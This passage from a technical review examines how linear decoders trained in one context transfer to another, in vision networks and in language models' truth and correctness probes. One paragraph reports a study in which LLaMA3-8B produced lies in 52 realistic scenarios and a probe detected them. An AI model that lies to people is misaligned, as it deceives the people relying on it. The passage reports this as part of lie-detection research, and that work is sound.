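Alignment is one of several differences between the two kinds of network that could account for the missing congruency effect. In layers 5 and 6 of the fitted networks, activity unrelated to the central bird's average effect spread over many more dimensions than in the task-optimised ones, and fewer units specialised in a single direction. Jaffe and colleagues suggest that fitting human behaviour requires a more complex code, because people's responses depend on position and layout as well as direction. They also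 analysed the fitted networks after 12,800 training updates and the task-optimised ones after 1,600, because the latter learned much faster.

### Could timing explain the mistakes?

*eLife* published *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* with its reviews. The journal's editors called the study important and the evidence solid, but noted "a gap between the model and the behavioral data". One reviewer argued that this gap undermines the geometric explanation.

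The fitted models differ from people in the timing of their errors. When the flankers point the wrong way, people's fastest responses are their least accurate, whereas the models' errors tend to be slow. A model gives a wrong answer only when that answer's rate is positive. Because the mean rate is negative, a positive rate is usually barely above zero, so the counter takes a long time to reach the threshold.

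Most models of the flanker task explain fast mistakes by making the flankers' influence strong at first and letting it fade as attention narrows onto the centre, or as the person inhibits the wrong response. The fitted models can't represent this change, because each of their counters rises at a constant rate throughout a trial. The reviewer suggested that the separation of the two codes might have arisen only because of this limitation. In a model with changing rates, the visual layers could stay the same while a filter at the decision stage gradually stopped using information from the flankers.

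Jaffe and colleagues replied that they were explaining why some people have larger average congruency effects than others, whereas changes during a trial explain why one person's fast responses are less accurate than their slow ones. Both processes could operate together. They also pointed out that the models capture one pattern related to timing, because the congruency effect on response time grows as responses get slower in both the models and the players. The distinction did not persuade the reviewer, because a poor account of how individuals make mistakes could also distort comparisons between individuals.

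*A Normative Theory of Decision Making from Multiple Stimuli* (2026) presents a later model that could explain the flankers' effect at the decision stage. In the model, a person continually updates probabilities for the identities of the central stimulus and the flankers. The correct response depends only on the central stimulus, and the flankers affect the decision only by changing the probabilities inferred for that stimulus. The model doesn't require any change in how the visual system represents the birds.

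The objection is strong when the fitted networks are used to draw conclusions about people. Flankers could influence these networks' responses only through constant rates, so the fitting may have placed in the visual layers an effect that belongs to the decision stage in humans. The objection is weaker as an explanation of why the codes separate at all, because the task-optimised networks, which were not trained to reproduce response times, separated the two codes even more. The constant rates might instead explain the overlap that remained in the fitted networks.

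In their reply, Jaffe and colleagues propose using networks with feedback connections, whose activations can change during a trial, together with rates that vary over time. If such models reproduced people's fast mistakes and the models' alignment still predicted which players had larger congruency effects, the geometric explanation would be much better supported. If the changing rates alone explained the differences between players, the correlation with alignment should disappear.

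## What the test has found in object-recognition networks

Transfer accuracy does not always rise steadily with depth in image classifiers. It can climb from chance in the early layers to about 90% in the deepest ones when the distractor is an object's size or angle, but it can drop in the last layer before the output when the distractor is the background of a photograph. Some of this variation comes from real differences between distractors, and some from how experimenters prepared the pictures and trained the decoders. These experimental choices can change the accuracy at the first layer of a single network from near chance to above 70%.

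Most of the networks are convolutional classifiers trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.4 million photographs. In most studies, experimenters kept the network's weights fixed and trained linear decoders on individual layers.

### Position and size

In *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*, Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025) used the two-object task from the rat experiments to test VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The training pictures showed the objects either from the front at different sizes or at a medium size from different angles. In the test pictures, both size and angle changed. A linear support vector machine scored close to 50% up to layer 4, then improved sharply and levelled off near 90% in the deepest layers. Its score passed the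 rats' average of about 70% between layers 6 and 8.

Vinken and Op de Beeck had used the same network and objects but reached a very different conclusion, because their decoder beat the rats using only the first layer. Muratore and colleagues attributed the disagreement to how the pictures were prepared. Rats have blurry vision and move their heads, so the team had blurred every picture, added noise, and shifted and tilted it at random. When they left out these steps, the first layer's average score rose above the rats'. That average combined scores near 100% for views close to the training views with scores near chance for the most distant ones.

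The random shifts probably matter because an early unit responds to only a small patch of the picture. If an object always appears in the same place, a decoder can learn which patches it covers, and that knowledge still works after a small change in size or angle. So the layer where tolerance seems to begin depends on both the network and how much the pictures vary within the training context.

Some of the tolerance comes from the architecture. A VGG-16 with random weights matched the rats' pattern of successes and failures across sizes and angles as closely as the trained one did (correlation about 0.8), but only in its deepest convolutional layers. A fully connected network with random weights did not improve with depth.

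Pooling can be essential for tolerating changes in position. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on handwritten digits in nine positions, leaving out some combinations of digit and position. Without the final pooling step, the network's accuracy at naming digits in the left-out combinations fell to the baseline.

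Comparisons with the brain are less favourable to deep layers. In *Understanding transformation tolerant visual object representations in the human brain*, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2022) compared eight ImageNet networks with functional MRI scans of people looking at real-world objects. For changes in position, size and other properties, they measured whether decoders trained before the change still worked after it, whether single voxels kept their order of preference among objects, and whether the pattern of similarities among objects stayed the same. In people, all three measures of tolerance increased along the ventral stream. The networks did not show this pattern, regardless of depth or recurrent connections. Training on stylised pictures, which encourages networks to use shape, made no difference.

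*Limits to visual representational correspondence* puts the contrast more strongly, reporting that invariance fell from lower to higher layers in 14 networks. It describes this invariance as preserving the relationships among objects, a stricter requirement than decoder transfer. For example, shrinking the pictures could move a layer's activations for dogs closer to those for cats but leave both on their original sides of the decoder's boundary. The similarities would change, but the decoder would still get every answer right. The brain's advantage in decoder transfer may also come partly from the mixing of neurons' responses within voxels.

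### Viewpoint

A network that has seen one car only from the front and another only from the side may not recognise the first car from the side. Madan and colleagues studied this problem by training whole networks, so every layer learned from the same restricted set of pictures.

The researchers arranged the pictures in a grid with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. One dataset contained photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six angles. Another contained 15,000 computer-generated street scenes with five car models, each seen from five ranges of angle. They reserved one cell in every row and column for testing, so the networks saw every category and every viewpoint during training, but never in the reserved combinations.

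They then varied how many of the other combinations they used for training, while keeping the total number of pictures fixed. Training on more combinations made the networks somewhat worse at familiar combinations and much better at new ones. The networks still improved on new combinations when the added viewpoints were progressively further from the test viewpoints, so the improvement wasn't just due to training views that looked more like the test views.

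The task was to report both the category and the viewpoint of an object. Two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint, did much better on new combinations than a single network whose layers served both tasks. On familiar combinations, the shared network did equally well or slightly better. Size does not explain the difference, because the separate networks still did better on new combinations when they had an eighth as many units as the shared one.

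Madan and colleagues looked for the reason in single units. For each unit they averaged the activations in every cell of the grid and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. For a unit that mainly codes category, they defined

selectivity = (a − b)/(a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest activation for the preferred category)

specialisation = √(selectivity × invariance)

where a is the average activation for the unit's preferred category and b is the average for the other categories. A unit that responds equally to one car from every angle, and never to any other car, scores 1. A unit that responds to that car only from the front is just as selective, but its invariance is 0 and so is its score.

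The median score rose with the number of training combinations and was higher in the separate networks, in line with their accuracy on new combinations. This supports the idea that specialised units help, but the score does not detect codes spread over many units. Rotating the activation space would mix category and viewpoint in every unit and lower the scores, but a linear decoder could still do just as well.

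### Invariant units or specialised parts of the network

A network can also cope with a distractor by learning a separate solution for each context. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, designed an experiment to distinguish this from invariance. They trained a version of AlexNet to recognise the faces of 388 people, and ResNet-18 to classify ImageNet pictures. The training set included normal pictures for every category, but transformed ones, such as blurred or rotated pictures, for only some. They then tested the networks on transformed pictures from both groups of categories.

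When the training pictures included transformed versions of only a few categories, the networks recognised transformed pictures of those categories almost perfectly. They failed on transformed pictures of the other categories, mostly mistaking them for one of the few. The transformation had become a cue to the category, since a blurred face in training always belonged to one of a handful of people.

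As the number of transformed categories grew, accuracy on transformed pictures of the remaining categories improved. The improvement was large for blurring and for high-pass filtering, which keeps mainly fine detail. It was only a few percentage points for rotations of 90 and 180 degrees, even when most categories had appeared rotated. Zaidi and colleagues suggest that rotation is harder because it rearranges the parts of an object, and feedforward networks are poor at relating distant parts.

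They measured the invariance of each unit with

h = 1 − |a′ − a|/(a′ + a)

where a is the unit's activation for the normal picture and a′ its activation for the transformed one. A unit that responds equally to both has a score of 1, while one that responds to only one of them has a score of 0. They averaged h over the pictures that activated the unit, because a unit that stays silent for both versions doesn't help to recognise either.

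In the second-to-last layer, average invariance rose with accuracy on the categories that the network had never seen transformed. Invariance was almost the same for these categories as for those the network had seen transformed, except when it had seen only a few categories transformed. So networks seem to use invariant units when they have seen many categories transformed, and some other solution when they have seen only a few.

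Zaidi and colleagues conclude that invariance drives the transfer to other categories, but their evidence is mostly correlational. Silencing the units that were inactive for a picture reduced accuracy by less than 1%, while silencing the active ones nearly eliminated it. This shows that the active units matter, but not that the invariant active units matter more than the rest. Silencing the most and the least invariant active units separately would be a more direct test.

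### Backgrounds and rare combinations

In the Waterbirds photographs, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so the dataset can be used to test tolerance to backgrounds. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained linear decoders on different layers of networks that others had already trained on Waterbirds and similar datasets. They trained each decoder on the same pictures as its network, so the misleading relationship was still present. The table gives accuracy for the combination of class and misleading property (in Waterbirds, the background) where accuracy was lowest. "Last layer" means the last one before the network's own classifier.

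| Dataset | Network | Decoder on last layer | Decoder on best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA (hair colour, with gender misleading) | ResNet-50 | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA (several misleading properties) | ResNet-18 | 20.8% | 46.0% |

These decoders are more like pooled decoders trained on a badly unbalanced mixture of contexts than decoders trained in a single context. Uselis and Oh also chose the best layer using labelled pictures with a different mixture. An experimenter without such pictures would not know which layer to choose.

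The choice of pictures used to train the decoder explains some of the results better than a lower tolerance of backgrounds in the last layer does. When the Waterbirds decoders learned from new pictures with a different mixture of backgrounds, they scored 93.9% on the last layer and 94.0% on the layer before it. The last layer had therefore kept the information about the birds, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' retraining experiments. The large gap between the layers appeared only when the decoder learned from pictures on which the network had trained.

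A network may memorise rare training pictures, giving them activations that new pictures of the same kind don't share. A decoder trained on the memorised pictures then learns the wrong boundary. Uselis and Oh mention memorisation as a possible cause, and their own measure of sensitivity supports it. For each group, such as blond men, they calculated

sensitivity = |1 − D(training, test)/D(training, training)|

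where D is the average squared distance between the activations for pictures in the two sets. For rare groups in the two face datasets, the score was higher in the last layer than in earlier ones. They interpret this as greater sensitivity to the shift in distribution. But both sets contain the same kind of picture, so the comparison measures how differently a layer treats familiar and new examples, not how it responds when the distractor changes. Training the decoders on pictures that the network has never seen would separate the two effects.

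### Flankers and occlusion

Nearby objects can interfere with a target more directly than a background does. Psychologists often study this with a vernier, a pair of vertical lines with a small sideways offset between them. People find it harder to judge the direction of the offset when a square surrounds the lines, an effect called crowding. Adding more squares can make the task easier again. Psychologists call this uncrowding and attribute it to the squares forming a group separate from the lines.

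*Beyond Bouma's window* explains why AlexNet should show crowding but not uncrowding. Each layer combines the target and nearby flankers within the same receptive fields, which should make the offset harder to decode. Adding squares further away cannot undo this. Doerig, Bornet and colleagues (2020), in *Crowding reveals fundamental differences in local vs. global processing*, argued that the failure to show uncrowding is a basic limit of feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output.

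A later experiment counts against that conclusion. In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) trained vernier decoders on pictures where the vernier and the flankers were apart, and tested them on pictures where the two overlapped. A network trained on ImageNet did not show uncrowding, but it did after the researchers fine-tuned its weights. The architecture can therefore produce the effect, even though training it to classify photographs does not.

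A similar difference appeared when decoders had to detect a contour made of 12 aligned elements among 244 randomly oriented ones. The best layer of AlexNet reached less than 60% with random weights, 68% after ImageNet training and 94.3% after fine-tuning on contours. These are pooled decoders, since the background varied in both training and test pictures. The first two scores show that the network had little readable information to transfer before fine-tuning.

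Occlusion can cause a threshold shift. Muratore and colleagues trained decoders on uncovered objects, then tested them on objects covered by masks that left only small openings. In early tests the decoders got every picture of one object right and every picture of the other wrong, which gives 50% accuracy if the two are equally common. Adding covered objects to the training pictures fixed this, but even then only VGG-16's deepest layers matched the rats.

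### Image style

Photographs and sketches of the same object differ in colour, texture and shading, so image style is a difficult distractor to tolerate. In *Inferotemporal Cortex Underlies Primate Generalization Capabilities and Brain-Aligned Models Generalize Better*, Gusti Bagus, Bocini and colleagues (2024) trained linear decoders to recognise ten kinds of object in realistic computer-generated pictures, then tested them on 12 other styles, including sketches, cartoons, silhouettes and paintings. They did this for 155 networks, using the layer in each that researchers treat as the counterpart of inferotemporal cortex (IT).

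Networks whose activations better predicted the responses of real IT neurons also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.46. But the fitted curve is

accuracy = 0.51 × e^(0.26 × IT similarity)

which rises only from 52% to 60% as similarity goes from 0.1 to 0.6. The decoder chose between two objects at a time, so chance was 50%, and most of these networks transferred poorly across styles. The decoders may have had too few training pictures. For the monkey recordings, Gusti Bagus and colleagues estimated that matching people on the new styles would take about 800 recording sites and 1,000 training pictures, a figure they extrapolated from smaller samples.

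Training a network called CORnet-S to make its activations more like those of IT, while it continued to learn ImageNet, improved its transfer to new styles. Further training on ImageNet alone had no effect. This is stronger evidence that similarity to IT improves transfer than the correlation across networks is.

Reducing objects to outlines had a stranger effect in VGG-16. Muratore and colleagues trained decoders to distinguish a three-lobed object, the tripod, from other objects, then presented distorted tripods as solid shapes and as outlines. They counted how often the decoders gave the same answer to both versions. Agreement fell below 50% in layers 9 to 11, then recovered to about 70% at the end of the network, close to the rats' level.

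A threshold shift is enough to explain agreement below 50%, even though such low agreement looks like a reversed code. In layers 10 and 11, the decoders answered "tripod" for less than 20% of the solid shapes but about 80% of the outlines. If "tripod" makes up a share p of one set of answers and r of the other, the two sets can agree on at most 1 − |p − r| of the shapes. With shares of 20% and 80%, agreement can't exceed 40%, even if the decoder ranks the outlines in the same order as the solid shapes.

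The team also mapped which parts of the image made the decoder more likely to answer "tripod", and these maps count against a reversal too. From about layer 7 onwards, the maps for solid shapes correlated positively with those for outlines. The correlation was fairly stable, although lower than in rats. A reversed code would have produced a negative correlation.

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cue-invariant geometric structure of the population codes in macaque V1 and V2*, trained decoders to identify boundary shapes drawn in one style and tested them on another. Before the test, they aligned the activity patterns for the two styles with a Procrustes transformation, which rotates one set to match the other as closely as possible. Transfer was better in V1 than in V2, and they report a similar phenomenon in AlexNet.

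These scores are not comparable with ordinary transfer accuracy, because a rotation can line up two perpendicular coding axes and so let a fully context-specific code pass the test. In the recordings, transfer persisted even after the team removed the correlations between each neuron's preferences in different styles. The procedure shows that the shapes keep the same arrangement relative to one another, but a fixed readout works only if they also keep the same orientation in activation space.

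### Orientation and the curvature of the code

The contexts can also be different ranges of the target variable itself. *Generalizable Representation Geometry for Grating Stimuli in Primary Visual Cortex* (2025) describes decoders trained on the responses of mouse V1 to gratings (striped patterns) within a restricted range of orientations. The decoders also worked on orientations outside that range, and their performance there correlated with the dimensionality and curvature of the surface that the responses form in activation space.

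The two-context formula suggests why a decoder can transfer over a longer distance when the network's responses follow a straighter curve. As a grating turns, the average response traces a curve, and the local coding axis points along it. If the curve is an arc of radius R, moving a distance L along it turns the coding axis by L/R radians. If the threshold doesn't shift, transfer multiplies the margin by cos(L/R), so a move of about one radius cuts the margin almost in half.

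No code for orientation lets a decoder correctly indicate, over the whole range, which of two gratings is slightly further clockwise. The decoder's output would have to keep rising as the grating turned, but a grating looks the same after half a turn, so the output must return to its starting value.

A similar geometry appeared in PredNet, a network trained to predict the next frame of natural videos. This training is *self-supervised*, meaning it needs no human labels. A network can therefore develop a code that supports transfer without learning to name objects, although this result does not show that prediction is better than classification for this purpose.

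### Where transfer rises and where it falls

The clearest results on depth come from two studies that measured several layers of the same network:

| Study and network | Change between training and test | Early or middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muratore and colleagues, VGG-16 | new combinations of size and angle | near 50% up to layer 4 | about 90% |
| Muratore and colleagues, VGG-16 | solid shapes to outlines (agreement) | below 50% in layers 9 to 11 | about 70% |
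| Uselis and Oh, ResNet-50 | rare combinations of bird and background | 86.7% in layer 7 | 79.4% in layer 8 |
| Uselis and Oh, ResNet-50 | rare combinations of hair colour and gender | 80.6% in layer 5 | 56.0% in layer 8 |

The rises and falls are hard to compare because only the ResNets had already been trained on the pictures used to train the decoders. VGG-16 had been trained on ImageNet, not on the objects in the rat task, so it could not have memorised them. A fairer comparison would test both kinds of distractor on a single network, using decoder training pictures that the network was not trained on.

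Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some last layers still do worse than earlier ones when the decoder is trained on pictures from the new distribution. In Uselis and Oh's tests, the best earlier layer led by 6.3 percentage points on MultiCelebA and by 16.8 points on digits with misleading colours.

The last layers may also discard information that the network's own task doesn't need. Chou and colleagues discuss earlier studies of a "tunnel effect", in which decoders for unfamiliar data become less accurate in later layers as the activations spread over fewer dimensions. They found a related pattern in 20 network designs, each with an older set of ImageNet weights and a newer set that was more accurate on ImageNet. Where the older weights gave higher-dimensional object representations, by a measure of the dimensions that matter for classification, decoders for other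 datasets were also more accurate with those weights. The decoders learned new categories from labelled examples, so their accuracy reflects what information remains in a layer, not whether a fixed decoder would transfer.

The drop is sometimes smaller in vision transformers. When Uselis and Oh trained decoders on clean pictures from 100 categories and tested them on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones, the best earlier layer beat the last by about 1 percentage point in a vision transformer and 3 in a ResNet-18. On the digits with misleading colours, the gap was 1.1 points in the transformer and 16.8 in the ResNet. They used networks that others had trained, so differences in training, as well as in architecture, could explain the transformer's smaller gaps.

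## The same test in language models

In language models, the target variable is usually whether a statement is true or whether the model's own answer is correct. A context is a set of texts that share a topic, a grammatical form or a task. Decoders trained on comparisons of numbers can be more than 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words. But decoders trained on plain statements about cities can get almost every negated statement wrong. Much of the research since 2023 has tried to reconcile these results.

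### From pictures to sentences

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so experimenters usually train decoders on the activations at the last token of a statement, often the full stop. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, checked this choice in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They ran a model on two prompts that differed only in a city's name, which made one statement true and the other false. Copying the activations at the end of the true statement into the run on the false one pushed the model's answer towards "TRUE".

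Each main dataset uses one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y", and has equal or nearly equal numbers of true and false statements. A decoder learns from one dataset and then classifies the statements in another.

The contexts are much less controlled than those of the arrow displays. A program can reverse the surrounding arrows and leave everything else alone, but moving from statements about cities to statements about Spanish words changes the topic, the vocabulary, and the sentence's length and structure. The new statements may be harder for the model, or true statements may be more predictable as text in one dataset than in the other. Any of these differences could rotate the coding axis, so a failed transfer between two datasets doesn't show which distractor variable caused it.

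Experimenters can regain some control by changing only one word, but even inserting "not" changes how a statement's truth relates to its probability. In LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of a statement about a city correlates with the probability the model assigns to the text (r = 0.85). For negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because France is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in".

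Most of these studies report the AUC or centre the activations, which reduces or removes the effect of threshold shifts.

### Why negation reverses the code

Negation is the nearest thing in this research to the reversing surround. There are four kinds of statement:

| Statement | True? | Contains "not"? | City and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | no | yes |
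| Paris is in Australia | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes | yes |

In the two-context formula, s is then the effect of truth averaged over both forms, d is the effect of the word "not", and q is the part of truth's effect that reverses with negation. A unit that responds when the city and country belong together contributes only to q, because its response indicates truth in every plain statement and falsehood in every negated one.

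Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found such a failure in LLaMA 30b. They trained decoders on plain statements about several topics, then tested them on a new topic in plain and negated form. The ranges cover three layers:

| Test topic | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated, after training also included the other topic's negations |
|---|---|---|---|
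| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Their decoders were small four-layer neural networks, not linear decoders. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the decoders had probably learned something that correlates with truth in the training data, rather than truth itself. Adding more topics could not have prevented this, because on any topic, the plain statements that are true are also the ones whose parts belong together.

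Marks and Tegmark offered a geometric explanation. One feature may correlate positively with truth in both datasets, while another correlates positively in one and negatively in the other. These features correspond to s and q. If the first dominates, the coding axes for the two datasets are aligned; if the second dominates, they point in opposite directions; and if both are strong, they are roughly perpendicular. In LLaMA-2-13B, the axes for plain and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, roughly perpendicular around layer 12 and aligned later.

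Replacing "larger" with "smaller" reverses the truth of every comparison, as inserting "not" does. In LLaMA-2-13B, a decoder trained on "larger" statements was right on only 7% of "smaller" statements, so q must have been longer than s. In LLaMA-2-70B, a decoder trained the same way was right on 55%.

The right baseline for that score is lower than chance. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained decoders on the wording alone, without the model's activations, and they scored 0% on the same transfer because any rule based on which number comes first is always wrong after the switch. The 70B model's activations therefore carried much more than word order, but not a code that transfers reliably. Marks and Tegmark's earlier plots of this model show the two datasets separating along a common direction. The plots include only the two directions with the most variance, which may be why they suggest better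 agreement than the decoder achieved.

### Two directions for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, attributed the failure with negation to two directions in activation space. True and false statements separate along the first direction in the same way whether or not they are negated, while negation reverses their separation along the second. The first direction corresponds to s and the second to q, so the coding axis is s + q for plain statements and s − q for negated ones.

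*Truth is Universal* claims that the same plane serves many topics and that Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B all have one. Finding such a plane for only one topic would mean little, because two axes can never span more than two dimensions. The paper reports that a decoder designed to separate the two directions was 94% accurate on simple statements. On 52 scenarios that were more realistic, in which LLaMA3-8B produced lies, the decoder was 95% accurate, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. The researchers acknowledge that the general direction could be a combination of other features, since nobody can test every change of context.

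The plane also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a linear decoder on plain city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the decoders were almost perfect on new plain statements. On negated statements, their AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. The decoders in the middle layers transferred well to negated statements.

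They then measured how much of the variance related to truth lay along each direction. At layer 7 the general direction accounted for about 10% and the reversing one for about 38%. If these shares are proportional to |s|² and |q|², and the two vectors are at right angles, the cosine between the coding axes is

(0.10 − 0.38)/(0.10 + 0.38) = −0.58

which is an angle of about 126 degrees. If the test statements' own decoder had a margin of three standard deviations, the two-context formula would then give an AUC below 0.01 after transfer, in line with the measured values.

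At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each direction accounted for about 33%, so the same calculation gives a right angle. In later layers the general direction became dominant. Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional plane reflects a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth. On this evidence, Levinstein and Herrmann's result shows that a decoder trained only on plain statements is unreliable for detecting truth, but it does not show that the model lacks a code for truth that also holds for negated statements.

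The remedy is to train on equal numbers of plain and negated statements, so that the effects of q cancel and the pooled decoder's weights point along s. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements to the training data improved average accuracy on other datasets, with most of the gain on negated Spanish translations. Adding "smaller" statements to "larger" ones also helped, even on datasets unrelated to numbers.

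### Truth or probable text

The decoders that scored over 95% on Spanish translations, the result that begins this section, were trained on both kinds of number comparison. The result held in the 13B and 70B models with three ways of fitting the decoder. The transfer is impressive because numbers and Spanish vocabulary have little in common.

But truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so a decoder that tracked only probability would also do well. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained decoders on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These decoders were accurate on the Spanish statements but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Probability therefore can't explain the good results on negated statements, though it may contribute to the Spanish score.

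They also tested whether the models use these directions. A *mass-mean* decoder has weights that point from the average false statement to the average true one, as in the two-context formula. They computed this direction from city statements and their negations, added it to the activations for a false Spanish translation, and ran the rest of LLaMA-2-13B. The effect was 0.85, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model is as confident in the false statement as in a true one. Subtracting the direction from true statements had an effect of 0.97. Directions found by logistic regression had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of decoder classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

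A direction learned in one context can thus change a model's answers in another, which is stronger evidence of a shared code than transfer accuracy alone. Using Spanish statements again weakens the case that the code represents truth. Mass-mean directions learned from probable and improbable text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on the same statements.

### One direction or many

The studies above decode whether a statement in the input is true. Other studies ask a language model a question and decode whether its answer is correct, and these decoders transfer less well.

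Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear decoders on seven datasets of questions about general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Decoders transferred between some of the general-knowledge datasets, but those for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the decoder weights for two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and NQ, had a cosine similarity above 0.7. For most other pairs it was below 0.5, which the paper calls near-orthogonal.

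That description is too strong for the upper end of the range. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, which halves the margin. In the two-context model, if a dataset's own decoder has an AUC of 0.90, a decoder transferred from another dataset at that angle would still have an AUC of 0.74. Azizian and colleagues found that the cosine explained only 35% of the variance in the loss of performance.

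They suggest that transfer fails because activations from different tasks form separate clusters. In the formula, the distance between clusters is part of d, which doesn't affect the AUC. The clusters may be a sign that the model processes the tasks differently, but the drop in AUC must come from the coding axes or the scatter around them. Their other geometric evidence is that decoders restricted to a few units use almost entirely different units for each task. This is also hard to interpret, because the choice of units may be almost arbitrary if several carry similar information.

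Two 2026 papers report even lower cosines. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, the directions for correct answers to two sets of science questions and to TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions, had cosines no higher than 0.31 in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Most were below 0.17 in absolute value. *The Confidence Manifold* also reports that decoders trained on TruthfulQA had AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth, HaluEval, their AUCs were 0.18 to 0.47, although a decoder trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The correctness signal was therefore present, but the transferred decoders ranked incorrect answers above correct ones more often than not.

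The cosine between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions had an absolute value of only 0.08, which by itself would predict an AUC near 0.5. The lowest AUC, 0.18, corresponds to a cosine of about −0.39 if the dataset's own decoder scores 0.99. This gap suggests that activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the angle alone misleading.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in Llama-3.3-70B. Across pairs of datasets, the plain cosine explained 56% of the variance in transferred AUC. The covariance-weighted cosine, which measures how closely two decoders' outputs agree, explained 98%. But a decoder whose outputs closely match those of an accurate decoder must also be accurate, so the result doesn't explain why the outputs agree.

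### Evidence for broad transfer

Ying and colleagues also present some of the best evidence for a widely shared code. They used Gemini-3-Pro, a Google language model, to generate true and false statements of four kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. They then removed poor statements by hand. A fifth dataset described ethical and unethical behaviour. Decoders trained and tested on the same kind of statement had AUCs above 0.95, and decoders trained on any one of the five datasets transferred well to the others.

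Poulis and colleagues found good transfer between even less similar contexts. At layer 25, a decoder trained on sums with a single operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUC of 0.96 on three kinds of factual statement about cities. Prompting the model to judge correctness raised the average to 1.0.

This transfer largely failed on their harder tasks. One task asked whether exactly two cities in a list of two were in a given country, and another asked the same sort of question about a list of five. A decoder trained on the shorter lists had an AUC of 0.57 on the longer ones, while a decoder trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. In the two-context model, this loss corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees. Both tasks used the same kinds of fact, so missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the loss, but sentence length might, because longer lists make longer sentences. On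 a task with three arithmetic operations, even a decoder trained on that task reached only 0.59 under one prompt, so there was almost nothing to transfer.

Decoders also transferred between contexts in recent reasoning models. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes decoders trained on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They scored 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Further training on 19 GPQA questions barely changed either score, but 19 examples are too few to show how well a decoder trained fully on GPQA would do. The decoders also learned how much weight to give each token, so they were not purely linear.

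### What training on many datasets can recover

A code can be partly shared and partly specific to each dataset. Suppose that the coding axis in dataset k is s + qₖ, where s is common to all the datasets and qₖ is particular to one. If all the qₖ are equally long and at right angles to s and to each other, the cosine between any two axes is

|s|²/(|s|² + |q|²)

A decoder trained on n datasets averages their axes. The specific parts shrink in the average while s remains, so the cosine between the decoder's weights and the axis of a new dataset is

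|s|²/√((|s|² + |q|²/n)(|s|² + |q|²))

The table starts from a pairwise cosine of 0.17 and assumes that the new dataset's own decoder has an AUC of 0.90:

| Training datasets | Cosine with new dataset's axis | AUC on new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| unlimited | 0.41 | 0.70 |

Training on more datasets helps, but it can't supply the part of the code that is specific to the new dataset. This may be why studies disagree about the value of mixed training data. Azizian and colleagues trained decoders on six datasets and tested them on the seventh, and performance still dropped substantially. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used more than 40 datasets. According to Ying and colleagues, decoders trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, while those trained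 on the large collection generalised robustly.

Real gains can be larger than those in the table. *The Confidence Manifold* compared decoders trained on TruthfulQA alone with decoders trained on three datasets and tested on another. For Qwen2-7B, training on three datasets raised the AUC by 0.31 on one dataset and 0.28 on a second. For the older GPT-2 models, the gain was at most about 0.05. TruthfulQA's misconceptions may make it an unusually poor dataset to train on.

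Ying and colleagues looked directly for shared and dataset-specific directions. They trained a decoder on all their datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first direction they found was between 85% and 100% accurate on every dataset. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that were accurate on one dataset and close to chance on the rest. The same layer therefore contains both kinds of direction, and a decoder trained on one dataset can use a mixture of them.

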